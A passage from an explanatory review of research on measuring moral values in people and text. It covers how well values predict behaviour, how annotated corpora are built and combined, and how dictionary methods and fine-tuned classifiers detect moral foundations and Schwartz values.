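In the American sample, moral concerns explained 69% of the variation in effective precautions, far more than in most research on values and behaviour. The wording and order of the questions probably explain much of this. The researchers asked how relevant "whether I am respecting the rules established by my government" would be to wearing a mask at a party, rather than asking about authority in general. Earlier in the same survey, participants had said how often they wore masks, and people like their answers to be consistent.

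Pizza and colleagues surveyed another 170 parents five months later, found a similar pattern, and described the American results as stable. In the second survey, however, purity no longer significantly predicted vaccination, and authority no longer predicted ineffective precautions. The two surveys' margins of error for purity overlap, so that change may be due to chance, but the second survey doesn't confirm the first on either point.

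### Why general values predict conduct poorly

van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, looked at more ordinary behaviour in three Dutch samples of between 1,396 and 2,379 people. For volunteering, informal care and food, they used care and fairness items from the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. For pandemic rules, they used four of Curry's cooperation values: group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness. All of the behaviour was self-reported.

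The table shows the largest coefficient for any value in each analysis. A coefficient of 0.10 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the value score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the behaviour, given the same age, gender and education. The last column shows how much of the variation the values explained beyond those background characteristics.

| Self-reported behaviour | Values measured | Largest coefficient | Added variance |
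|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of informal care | Care and fairness | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.1% |
| Pandemic hygiene | Four cooperation values | 0.10 | 1.8% |
| Not visiting vulnerable people | Four cooperation values | 0.08 | 1.3% |
| Social distancing | Four cooperation values | 0.15 | 2.7% |
| Days eating chicken | Care and fairness | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.0% |
| Eating meat replacements | Care and fairness | 0.07 | 0.5% |

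Care and fairness did not significantly predict volunteering either, which seems to conflict with the Swedish team's findings on charity. But the Dutch question combined human rights groups with churches, and the two may attract people with quite different values.

The exception was a set of questions about care and fairness towards animals, which predicted eating meat replacements with a coefficient of 0.23 and explained a further 4.7% of the variation. Once the researchers included these questions, the general values no longer had a significant effect. The animal questions barely predicted how often people ate chicken (−0.07), perhaps because some people who avoid chicken eat beef instead.

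Part of the weakness comes from measurement. The pandemic study used only three items per value, and people's answers to them were not very consistent. A rough correction for this inconsistency in the measures of both the value and the behaviour would raise the largest coefficient from 0.15 to about 0.24. Van den Berg and colleagues give a similar upper range for earlier research, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.3. Correlations of that size explain 4–9% of the variation in behaviour. They suspect that even these figures are too high, because journals tend to publish positive results.

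The explanation starts from psychologist James Rest's account of four stages between a value and an action. Suppose Omar cares a great deal about other people's suffering, and his manager keeps humiliating a colleague in meetings.

1. **Awareness.** Omar has to notice that the situation involves harm. He may take the manager's remarks for friendly teasing.
2. **Judgement.** He has to weigh care against other values. He may think that a good employee supports the manager in public.
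3. **Intention.** He has to put his judgement ahead of his own interests. He may be hoping for a promotion.
4. **Behaviour.** He has to carry out his decision. The meeting may end before he finds the right words.

If Omar had a 70% chance of getting through each of the four stages, he would act on his concern only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The real process is less orderly, because people may also decide what they want to do first and then persuade themselves that nobody is suffering. Behaviour can also shape values, so the weak correlations do not show that values cause behaviour. This account does not depend on whether Haidt's model is right, because it applies whether Omar reasons or follows his intuition.

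Competing values are the hardest problem for prediction, because people can rate every value as important on a questionnaire. Van den Berg and colleagues give the example of a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty and refuses to rush through a friend's permit. If that friend and a stranger were both drowning, people would still expect him to save his friend. The same value can also lead people to opposite actions. Caring about others may lead one person to speed to get their mother to hospital and another to keep to the limit to protect pedestrians.

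Even when values predict a person's behaviour only weakly, they can still be useful to an agent that acts on that person's behalf. If Omar stays silent because he is afraid, he may well still want an assistant to help him write a complaint. An agent that learned only from his behaviour would learn only that he stays silent.

### How well a system could predict conduct

A system with someone's answers to a general values questionnaire should expect a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.3 with any particular behaviour, and sometimes none. Suppose that it guesses that everyone who scores above the median on a value also does more than the median amount of a related behaviour, and that everyone else does less. If both follow a bell curve, it would do this well:

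| Correlation | Variance explained | Correct guesses per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60 |

A system that infers values from text would predict behaviour less well than a questionnaire, because it adds its own errors. If its estimates correlate at 0.5 with the questionnaire scores, and the scores correlate at 0.2 with the behaviour, its estimates would correlate with the behaviour at about 0.1, assuming its errors are unrelated to the behaviour.

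Asking about values in a particular setting is the most promising way to improve on this. Van den Berg's dissertation, *Moral Values, Behaviour, and the Self* (2023), recommends measuring values within a clearly defined context and beginning with qualitative research. However, the answers are then less useful in other settings. Knowing that someone is concerned about farm animals may help an agent plan their meals, but probably won't help it handle their dispute with a neighbour. Questions can also become so specific that they amount to asking people what they do, as in the pandemic survey.

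Small correlations are more useful for predicting the behaviour of groups than of individuals. At a correlation of 0.2, about 56% of people who score above the median on a value would also be above the median on the behaviour, compared with 44% of those who score below it. A charity choosing whom to write to could benefit from that difference, but an agent using it to guess what one person will do would be wrong about 44% of the time.

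## How is text labelled for moral values, and why do annotators disagree?

Researchers train value detectors on texts that people have labelled by hand, and test them on other texts labelled the same way. These labels are not fully reliable, because annotators with the same training often disagree about whether a text expresses a value. Researchers therefore need a rule for combining several annotators' answers into one label. In one part of a widely used corpus, more than half of the moral labels come from ties that the researchers counted as a yes.

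### The main corpora

Much of the labelled data in English comes from four large collections. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, by Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, describes 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. At least three of the 13 undergraduate annotators labelled each tweet.

Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, did the same for comments from 12 Reddit forums about US politics, French politics and everyday life. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then gave most of the work to the best five. Their labels follow the 2023 revision of moral foundations theory, which replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. They added a "thin morality" label for moral judgements that fit no foundation, such as "that's just wrong".

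Frederic Hopp and colleagues had crowdworkers mark passages in news articles to build a word list called the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, count 73,001 annotations on 54,867 passages, an average of about 1.3 per passage. At least two-thirds of the passages therefore had only one annotator.

The fourth collection uses Schwartz's values. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) gathered 9,324 arguments, each with a conclusion, a premise and a stance for or against. Crowdworkers had written roughly four-fifths of them on set topics. The rest came from sources including a European Union consultation, an Indian debating site and a tenth-century Islamic text.

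| Corpus | Texts | Average length | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 35,108 | 19 words | 13 trained students | Ten poles of the five foundations, or non-moral |
| Reddit | 16,123 to 17,886 | 42 words | Mainly five trained students | Six foundations, thin morality |
| News | 54,867 | 28 words | 654 crowdworkers | Five foundations |
| Arguments | 9,324 | 30 words | Three crowdworkers per argument | 54 values in 20 categories |

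The reported corpus sizes differ between papers. Trager and colleagues give the lower Reddit figure, while *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists 17,886 comments and only 34,262 news passages. Two studies that name the same corpus may therefore have used different texts.

Moral language is rare in ordinary posts, so the Twitter and Reddit teams searched for it. Hoover and colleagues used software to score each tweet's similarity to lists of moral words. For each subject they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten poles, plus 500 others. Half of the Reddit comments came from the top 5% on a similar score. Even so, about six in ten Reddit comments received no moral label, whereas 94% of the arguments received at least two values. Neither figure measures how common moral language is in everyday writing, and both social media corpora probably underrepresent posts that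 make a moral point in unusual words.

### What annotators have to look for

The Twitter annotators used a coding guide to mark each of the ten poles as present or absent, or to mark the tweet as non-moral. They were told to use weak signals of moral feeling, but without "unfounded speculation about authorial intent". Early in the project they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels, and after that they worked independently. Hoover and colleagues asked them to be consistent, but not to raise agreement by using shortcuts in place of their own judgement. The Reddit annotators had much the same instructions, and also recorded how confident they were and whether the moral sentiment was explicit or implicit.

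For the arguments, crowdworkers answered a yes/no question about each of the 54 values, giving three answers per value and 162 per argument. The news data contain only positive labels, so when a passage has no loyalty label, it is unclear whether a reader considered loyalty and rejected it.

Many projects give annotators much less help. Reinig and colleagues found that only 22 of 54 papers that released a dataset, dictionary or similar resource had published their annotation guidelines. About half of those guidelines were a page or less, and these often lacked a definition of morality that annotators could apply.

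### How closely annotators agree

Raw agreement is misleading for rare labels, for the same reason that plain accuracy is. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 posts and each flags 50 for sanctity, but only 20 of these are the same posts. They agree on those 20 and on the 920 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 94%. Most of that would have happened by chance, since two people who each flagged 5% of posts at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

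kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score here is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa drops sharply when a label is rare, so both student-annotated corpora also come with a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For a yes/no label, this fixes chance agreement at 0.5, which simplifies the formula to 2 × observed agreement − 1. The same two annotators now score 0.88. With more than two annotators, observed agreement is the average over all pairs. Skorski and Landowska report these PABAK scores:

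| Foundation | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Any foundation | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

PABAK can be high for rare labels even when annotators agree only by chance. Two people who each flagged 5% of posts at random would get a PABAK of 0.81, about the same as the Reddit annotators got for loyalty and sanctity, the two rarest foundations in that corpus. In Hoover and colleagues' results for the Baltimore protest tweets, the positive pole of authority had a PABAK of 0.85 but a kappa of −0.01, because annotators found authority in only 17 of 5,593 tweets and hardly ever in the same ones. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, kappa for the same label was 0.54.

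The news scores are poor. Annotators who picked one of the five foundations at random for each passage would score 0.36. The perfect score for "any foundation" is meaningless because the data contain no negative labels.

Low agreement is common. Reinig and colleagues list agreement scores from 14 projects, and about half are below 0.5, although differences in method make the scores hard to compare. Most of the projects with high scores had first filtered their texts for moral language. Reinig and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a text is moral at all is harder than choosing the moral foundation. Their best evidence is a study of news sentences by Shahid and colleagues. Its annotators agreed slightly less often than chance would predict (−0.03) on whether a sentence was moral, but scored 0.85 on the foundation once they agreed that it was. The conclusion is plausible, though sentences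 that everyone recognises as moral are probably also the easiest to classify by foundation.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some texts appeal to several values, or to none in particular. One Reddit commenter called Bernie Sanders racist and added that they would naturally think the same of Marine Le Pen's supporters. One annotator labelled the comment as equality, another as care, purity and equality, and a third as loyalty and authority. Reinig and colleagues suspect that the annotators were matching single words to labels, such as "racist" to equality and "supporters" to loyalty, instead of asking what the commenter valued.

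Annotators may also disagree because they are labelling different people's values. Another commenter described the Dutch politician Geert Wilders as "worryingly on the fascist side of things". One annotator chose authority, probably with Wilders's values in mind, while the other two chose equality, which fits the commenter's values. Both labels are reasonable if nobody has specified whose values to label.

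Missing context adds to the disagreement. The social media corpora consist of single posts without the conversation around them, so someone who reads only "Well, she did promise" can't tell whether it is about an affair or an unpaid debt, or is a joke. Background knowledge matters too. Hoover and colleagues point out that the name of Freddie Gray, whose death in police custody set off the Baltimore protests, probably has a different moral meaning in Black Lives Matter tweets than in All Lives Matter tweets.

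Even with the context, annotators have to guess at intent. One Reddit comment asked whether President Macron should remove the Algerian dictator, and noted that France had done little to support the uprisings of 2010–2012. No annotator labelled it with a moral foundation. The remark about France could be a reproach for abandoning people in need, which would count as care or fairness, or a comment on strategy. The coding guide warns against speculation, but careful annotators can still disagree about which inferences are speculative.

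The annotators' own values probably also affect how they label text. Ten of the 13 Twitter annotators described themselves as liberal to some degree and two as conservative. The annotators averaged 3.67 on care and 1.46 on purity, on a scale from 0 to 5. Hoover and colleagues suspected that these leanings influenced the labels but had not tested this. The offensiveness studies, in which people who cared more about harm found comments slightly more offensive, make some influence likely, but two conservatives are too few to measure it.

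A bias shared by all the annotators would not show up as disagreement. If 13 students overlooked the same appeals to sanctity, their labels for those passages would still agree. The arguments dataset has a similar risk, because all of its annotators had a Western background, including those who labelled the Islamic text.

### Three rules for combining answers

The most inclusive rule counts a value as present if any annotator flagged it. Skorski and Landowska report that the developers of several trained classifiers use this rule. It keeps subtle cases that most people miss, but it also keeps every careless positive label, and adding annotators can only increase the number of positive labels.

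Majority vote is stricter, although the Twitter and Reddit teams both define a majority as at least half, so two votes out of four are enough. Most of the election tweets had four annotators, and Hoover and colleagues' counts imply that about 1,800 of the roughly 3,400 moral labels in that part of the corpus came from ties. Requiring more than half of the votes would remove all the labels that came from ties.

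The Dawid-Skene model gives more weight to reliable annotators and produces a probability. For text *i*, the probability that the true label is *k* is

Pr(*z*ᵢ = *k*) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the true label, πₖ is the share of all texts with label *k*, and *y*ᵢⱼ is annotator *j*'s answer. The term θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ) is the probability that annotator *j* gives that answer when the true label is *k*, and ∏ multiplies these probabilities across the text's annotators. Because ∝ means "proportional to", the last step is to calculate the product for "present" and for "absent" and divide each by their sum.

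The model has no true labels to learn from. It estimates the shares and error rates that best fit all the annotations together, so annotators who often contradict the others are rated less reliable. Skorski and Landowska also add a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. Without it, the annotations would be equally consistent with everyone having swapped yes and no. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used a related program, MACE, to merge their crowdworkers' answers, then rechecked 727 arguments by hand, including those on which MACE was split about 50:50.

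### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of texts carry a value, and that each of three annotators catches half of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. This is close to Skorski and Landowska's estimates for Reddit, where annotators missed 41–57% of the texts with a given foundation and wrongly flagged 4–9% of the others. If one annotator says yes and two say no, the two products are:

- value present: 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125
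- value absent: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406

The probability that the value is present is 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0406), or about 0.24. With two yes votes, the second product falls to 0.0021 and the probability rises to about 0.85. The table shows the results of applying all three rules to 1,000 such texts, with a cut-off of 0.5 for Dawid-Skene.

| Yes votes | Texts | Probability | Any yes | Majority | Dawid-Skene |
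|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 784 | 0.02 | No | No | No |
| 1 | 159 | 0.24 | **Yes** | No | No |
| 2 | 44 | 0.85 | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| 3 | 13 | 0.99 | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

The value is really present in 100 of these texts. The any-yes rule finds about 88 of them but adds 128 false positives, so most of its positive labels are wrong. Majority vote adds only about 7 false positives but misses half of the texts that contain the value. A classifier trained on the any-yes labels would therefore predict the value far too often, while one trained on the majority-vote labels would often miss it. The choice of rule also affects whether large language models seem better or worse than people at this task.

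Dawid-Skene gives the same label as the majority here because all three annotators are equally reliable. If one of them instead correctly flagged 90% of the texts that carry the value and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, her yes could outweigh two noes. The probability that the text carries the value would be 0.73, so the model would label it as a yes. The result also depends on how common the value is. With the original three annotators, the probability after a single yes would be 0.54 if 30% of texts carried the value. In the social media corpora, that share depends partly on how the researchers picked the posts.

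### One label, or the disagreement itself?

Hoover and colleagues and Trager and colleagues both argue that moral judgement is subjective, and that pushing annotators to agree would hide real variation. Trager's team still chose its five main annotators partly for how well they agreed with others. If one reader in three sees an insult to something sacred, a majority vote discards that reader's view. When Trager's team fitted models to individual annotators, predictions improved modestly, mainly for the annotators who differed most from the majority, which gives some support for keeping such views. Part of the disagreement is therefore regular enough for a model to learn, although the model may be learning a habit, such as flagging generously, rather than a moral outlook.

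One reason to settle on a single label is that researchers need something to count, for example when they study whether appeals to loyalty rose during a war. Reinig and colleagues also argue that annotators may disagree because nobody told them whose values to label, in which case keeping all their answers preserves the confusion. They recommend marking who holds the value and whom it concerns. In American arguments about abortion, for instance, both sides appeal to care, but conservatives mean care for the unborn and liberals mean care for the women. A "care" label alone doesn't record that difference, even if every annotator chooses it.

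Dawid-Skene assumes that each text has one true label and treats disagreement as error, so it doesn't settle why annotators disagree. It would score an annotator who was unusually sensitive to sanctity as unreliable. The 0.24 in the example is the probability that the value is present, not the share of people who would see it in the text.

It seems best to clarify the question first and then keep every annotator's answer. Researchers can apply any of the three rules to stored answers later, but they can't recover the answers from a majority label. Individual answers are also more useful for an agent that serves one person, who may not read a text as the majority does. Asking annotators to relabel the same posts a few weeks later would help separate stable differences of outlook from carelessness, since answers that reflect a person's outlook should stay the same.

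Three answers are still too few to tell us much about how the public would divide. Even if the annotators were a random sample of the public, one yes in three would be statistically compatible with anywhere from about 1% to 91% of the public saying yes. These annotators were students, not a random sample.

Neither approach shows that the labels measure what researchers intend. Annotators who all match "racist" to equality will agree perfectly without considering what the writer values. Checking what the labels measure requires outside evidence, such as the writers' own explanations or questionnaire scores. Reinig and colleagues found little validation of either the datasets or the studies that analyse texts with these methods. Of 65 such studies, only 10 stated hypotheses and tested them for statistical significance.

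## How do word lists and trained classifiers find values in text?

A word list finds values by counting moral words, while a trained classifier learns from labelled examples which wordings go with which values. Classifiers match human labels much better than word lists do, but they are a good deal less accurate on texts unlike their training examples. Word lists remain popular because anyone can run one in minutes and see which words produced a score.

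### Scoring a text with a word list

Jesse Graham and colleagues published the first Moral Foundations Dictionary in 2009, to compare sermons from liberal and conservative American churches. In *Moral reckoning*, Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) count 295 words and word stems in it, with separate lists for the virtue and the vice of each foundation. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released version 2.0 in 2019, with about 2,100 entries. They started with words that experts had chosen, then used a word embedding to find and add others with similar meanings. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

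Suppose a list has "protect" and "suffer" under care and "betrayed" under loyalty, and the text is "They betrayed the nurses who protect patients and left them to suffer." The program splits the sentence into 12 words and looks up each one. It finds two matches for care and one for loyalty, then divides each count by 12, which gives 0.17 for care, 0.08 for loyalty and 0 for every other category. Without the division, long texts would score higher just for being long.

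The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, by contrast, has about 3,270 words taken from passages that crowdworkers highlighted in news articles. Each word has five estimated probabilities, one per foundation, that a person looking for that foundation highlighted it. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Word | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
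| betrayed | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| protect | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| suffer | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Sentence score (mean)** | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

This time the program divides by the number of matched words. Care still scores highest, but no foundation scores zero, so the 0.17 for fairness means little until the researcher knows what an ordinary sentence scores.

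The three dictionaries have few words in common. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 89.5% of the words in the extended dictionary appear in neither of the other two. It also reports that version 2.0 contains "deify" but not "deified", so whether a sentence counts as moral can depend on the tense of a verb.

### Sentences that fool the list

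"We had fair weather for the picnic" scores 0.14 on fairness because one of its seven words is "fair", and this is higher than the loyalty score of the sentence about the nurses. The program correctly links "She never betrayed a friend" to loyalty but scores it on the vice side, although the sentence praises her for being loyal.

Word lists can also attribute a quoted person's values to the speaker. Rehbein and colleagues give the example of a member of Germany's conservative CDU who told parliament that the Greens had been calling for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. Counting the word "fair" adds a point to the CDU's fairness score, even though the Greens were the ones appealing to fairness.

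Some errors come from the people who wrote the list. Version 2.0 puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care. Nguyen and colleagues compared Reddit posts that mention one or the other, and the posts with "mother" scored higher on care, as expected. A researcher who used this list to study how people write about their parents would partly be measuring the list-makers' stereotypes.

*Constructing Vec-tionaries to Extract Message Features from Texts* (2023) describes how to combine validated dictionaries with word embeddings, so that a text can score on words the original list lacks. The larger vocabulary still doesn't show whose view a sentence reports.

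### Do the scores match what people read?

Rehbein and colleagues tested dictionary methods on nearly 18,000 words of German party manifestos about immigration, culture and the media. Two trained coders read each text in full and marked every value, act or goal that the party presented as morally good or bad, such as "save the planet and the people". One coder marked 1,084 passages and the other marked 1,144. Four coders then assigned each passage to one of the six foundations in the 2023 revision, to liberty, or to a general moral category, or rejected it as not moral.

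The dictionary scores did not correlate with the human coding, and none of the methods reproduced the trends the coders found. This matters because political text is one of the main uses of these dictionaries. The human coding was also imperfect, since the two coders' passages overlapped 75–80% of the time but had identical boundaries less than half of the time. The corpus is small and covers three topics in one language, so the study doesn't prove that dictionaries fail everywhere.

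Graham and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they first tried their dictionary on speeches from Republican and Democratic conventions. They found nothing distinctive, so they turned to sermons, because preachers talk openly about right and wrong. Rehbein and colleagues complain that later researchers mostly ignored this and treated the dictionary as valid for any text.

A much larger study, *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (Stecker and Hopp, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It scored 810 manifestos from 29 countries with several ready-made tools, including all three dictionaries, and the tools gave very different results. When it repeated an earlier study of party ideology and moral language, changing the tool could reverse the direction of the effect. Hopp led the team that built the extended dictionary, so he had no obvious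 reason to want this result.

Some dictionary findings match what people would expect of political groups, but this is weak evidence that the dictionaries work, especially when another tool can produce the opposite pattern from similar texts. The Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* reports more loyalty and authority in the far-right outlet Breitbart and more care and fairness in the left-wing Huffington Post. *The moral compass of politics*, a dissertation that developed and validated dictionaries in French, German, Italian and Spanish, reports that the moral language of European parties follows predictable ideological patterns.

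Dictionaries are still useful for finding passages for people to read, and lists of moral words were used this way to build the Twitter and Reddit corpora. They also provide a simple baseline that more complicated methods should beat. They can support comparisons between large collections if someone has first checked them against human coding of the same kind of text. Averaging over thousands of texts removes random errors, but not errors that all lean the same way. For example, if one party quotes its opponents more than the other does, the comparison will be biased, and more data will only make the result look more precise.

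### How a classifier learns from labels

Most classifiers start from an encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa. The encoder turns a sentence into a list of several hundred numbers that depend on how the words combine, so "fair" affects the numbers differently in "fair weather" and "fair wages". A small final layer uses the list to calculate a probability for each moral value. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because a sentence may express several values or none.

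Training compares these probabilities with the human labels. For each value the program calculates a penalty called the loss:

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the predicted probability that a value is present, and *y* is 1 if the sentence is labelled with that value and 0 otherwise. If a sentence is labelled "loyalty", a prediction of 0.9 for loyalty gives a loss of 0.11, while a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The program adds up the losses for all the values, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the total, and repeats this over the whole training set several times.

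Rare values are hard to detect because a network can achieve a low loss by almost never predicting them. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, used data in which 8.6% of sentences express concern for the security of society but only 0.24% express humility. At that rate, the 44,758 training sentences would contain about 107 examples of humility. To address this, Yeste and Rosso tried changing the loss so that easy negatives, such as sentences that obviously have nothing to do with humility, count for less. The results became slightly worse and varied more between training runs.

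The other remedy is to change the threshold, the probability above which the program marks a value as present. The usual default is 0.5, but a model may rarely give a rare value a probability that high, even when the value is there. Researchers therefore try many thresholds on a validation set, a group of labelled texts kept out of training, and choose the best one for each value. They use a third group of texts for the final test. Adjusting the threshold usually helps, but it can be unreliable for rare values. A validation set of 14,904 sentences would contain only about 36 examples of humility, and a threshold that suits those examples may not suit others.

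### Mformer, MoralBERT and unfamiliar texts

Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer by fine-tuning RoBERTa on the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora, 87,135 texts in total. They counted a moral foundation as present in a text if any annotator had marked it. Mformer consists of five separate classifiers, one per foundation. A single network with five outputs needs less compute, but it scored 11–19% lower.

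AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with a given moral foundation than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC requires no threshold and, unlike F1, doesn't depend directly on how common a label is. On test texts from the same three sources, Mformer's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 on every foundation. A simpler statistical model built on ready-made sentence embeddings scored 0.76 to 0.81, and word counts scored lower still.

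The choice of method also changes what researchers conclude. An earlier study applied version 2.0 of the dictionary to Reddit posts about family and marriage and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty stood out.

MoralBERT, which Vjosa Preniqi and colleagues published in 2024, is a fine-tuned version of BERT that also separates virtues from vices. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) compare it with Mformer and their own newer system, CHARM. The version of MoralBERT they tested was trained only on tweets. Mformer was trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news, and CHARM on 30% of the same data plus a smaller set of tweets with richer labels. Each cell gives AUC, then F1.

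| Test texts | MoralBERT | Mformer | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.72 |
| Reddit comments | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.72 |
| News sentences | 0.61 / 0.33 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.83 / 0.55 |
| Online debate arguments | 0.77 / 0.47 | 0.86 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.54 |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.70 / 0.37 | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.77 / 0.46 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.50 |
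| Psychologists' short scenarios | 0.80 / 0.32 | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.89 / 0.67 |

The last four rows are out-of-domain for all three systems. Mformer's F1 is between 0.53 and 0.77 on its own sources and between 0.43 and 0.52 elsewhere. Its AUC falls less, and reaches 0.86 on debate arguments. So Mformer often still ranks unfamiliar texts in roughly the right order, even when its yes-or-no classifications are poor. A new threshold might recover some of the loss, but choosing one requires labelled examples from the new source.

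Errors in the labels can also lower a classifier's score on new texts. Mformer gave a high care score to the rule "People should temper honesty with compassion, especially when it comes to family", which the dataset's annotators had not labelled as care. Most readers would probably agree with the high score. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many of Mformer's apparent errors on the rules of thumb are labelling errors like this one. They think the labels also partly explain its weak results on news, since annotators had highlighted passages in whole articles and the researchers later split these into sentences.

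CHARM starts from Llama 3.1, a much larger language model, and fine-tunes a small part of it. It also uses scores from a word list based on Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, so a dictionary can help a classifier even if it works badly alone. Without those scores, CHARM's F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the short scenarios. Variety in the training texts mattered too, and leaving out the Reddit comments did the most damage. (On Twitter and Reddit data, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) also found fine-tuned models ahead of prompted ones.)

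### Schwartz values and the ValueEval tasks

For Schwartz values, much of the progress has come through ValueEval, a series of shared tasks in which teams build systems for the same labelled data and the organisers score them. The 2023 task used the arguments dataset and kept the test labels secret. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept all arguments with the same conclusion in the same part of the data, so that no system could score well by memorising a debate from training. They also set aside arguments from quite different sources, including the Islamic text and the *New York Times*, to test how robust the systems were.

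The 2024 task moved to single sentences and the nineteen refined values. Its English version has 74,231 sentences, many of them machine translations. About half express no value, and most of the others express only one.

Teams with strong entries typically fine-tuned an encoder (often DeBERTa), compensated for rare labels, tuned the thresholds and combined several models into an ensemble, which averages their predictions or takes a vote among them. The best English system in 2024, by Víctor Yeste, Mariona Coll-Ardanuy and Paolo Rosso, added a cascade, in which an early decision determines whether later ones are made.

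The absolute scores on this data are low. Yeste and Rosso report a macro-F1 of about 0.28 for a plain DeBERTa classifier with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.29 for a newer version with tuned thresholds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the nineteen values, with each value weighted equally. A program that flagged every value in every sentence would score about 0.06, so these classifiers have clearly learned something, but their labels for single sentences are unreliable.

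### Does a first "any value here?" step help?

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tested two ways to filter sentences before identifying specific values. Because half of the sentences express no value, a "presence" gate checked whether a sentence expressed any value. A group gate decided which of Schwartz's broad groups a sentence belonged to, such as conservation, which includes tradition and conformity. If a sentence failed a gate, the system could not output any of the values behind that gate.

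Gates in this design can lower recall because they remove labels but never add them. Suppose 100 sentences express tradition and a direct classifier finds 50 of them. If the group gate lets through 80% of those, 40 remain, and if the presence gate then lets through 90% of the 40, 36 remain. Recall falls from 0.50 to 0.36, although each gate is much more accurate than the classifier. Gates can still be worth using if they block enough false alarms to raise precision by more than they lower recall.

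In this study, the presence gate mostly didn't improve classification. On the full test set, F1 for telling apart the two broadest groups, "growth" and "self-protection", was 0.58 with or without the gate. Across the other three pairs of groups, the gate changed the best score by only 0.01 in either direction. F1 for the two broadest groups did rise from 0.58 to 0.77 on validation sentences that had passed the gate, but the gate had removed many easy negatives, and F1 tends to rise when values are more common among the remaining sentences.

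Group gates did no better than direct classifiers at finding individual values. For the eleven values in the growth group, the best system with a gate scored 0.271 and the best direct classifier scored 0.286. The direct classifier was significantly better in three of the four broadest groups. Yeste and Rosso trained each model only once and warn that differences of one or two points may be unstable, so the results are stronger evidence that gates don't help than that they do harm. Combining several classifiers was more reliable and raised the growth score to 0.303.

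These findings also suggest that the 2024 cascade may have won more because of good thresholds than because of its cascade design. Two of the cascade's three builders wrote this later study.

### Does the circle help?

Gates apply Schwartz's theory as a strict rule, while *Beyond Independent Labels* uses his circle of values as a mild preference. An ordinary classifier decides on each value separately, so it can label a sentence with both power and universalism, which lie on opposite sides of the circle. Yeste and Rosso left the classifier unchanged and added a last step that scores whole sets of labels. Each label contributes the amount by which it exceeds its threshold (measured in log-odds), neighbouring values raise the score by up to 0.1, and opposite values lower it by 0.2.

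Suppose power exceeds its threshold by 1.5 and universalism by 0.1. Power alone scores 1.5, while the two together score 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.4, so the program drops universalism. If universalism exceeded its threshold by 0.5, the program would keep both labels. The circle therefore affects only labels near their thresholds, which is sensible because people do write sentences about conflicting values.

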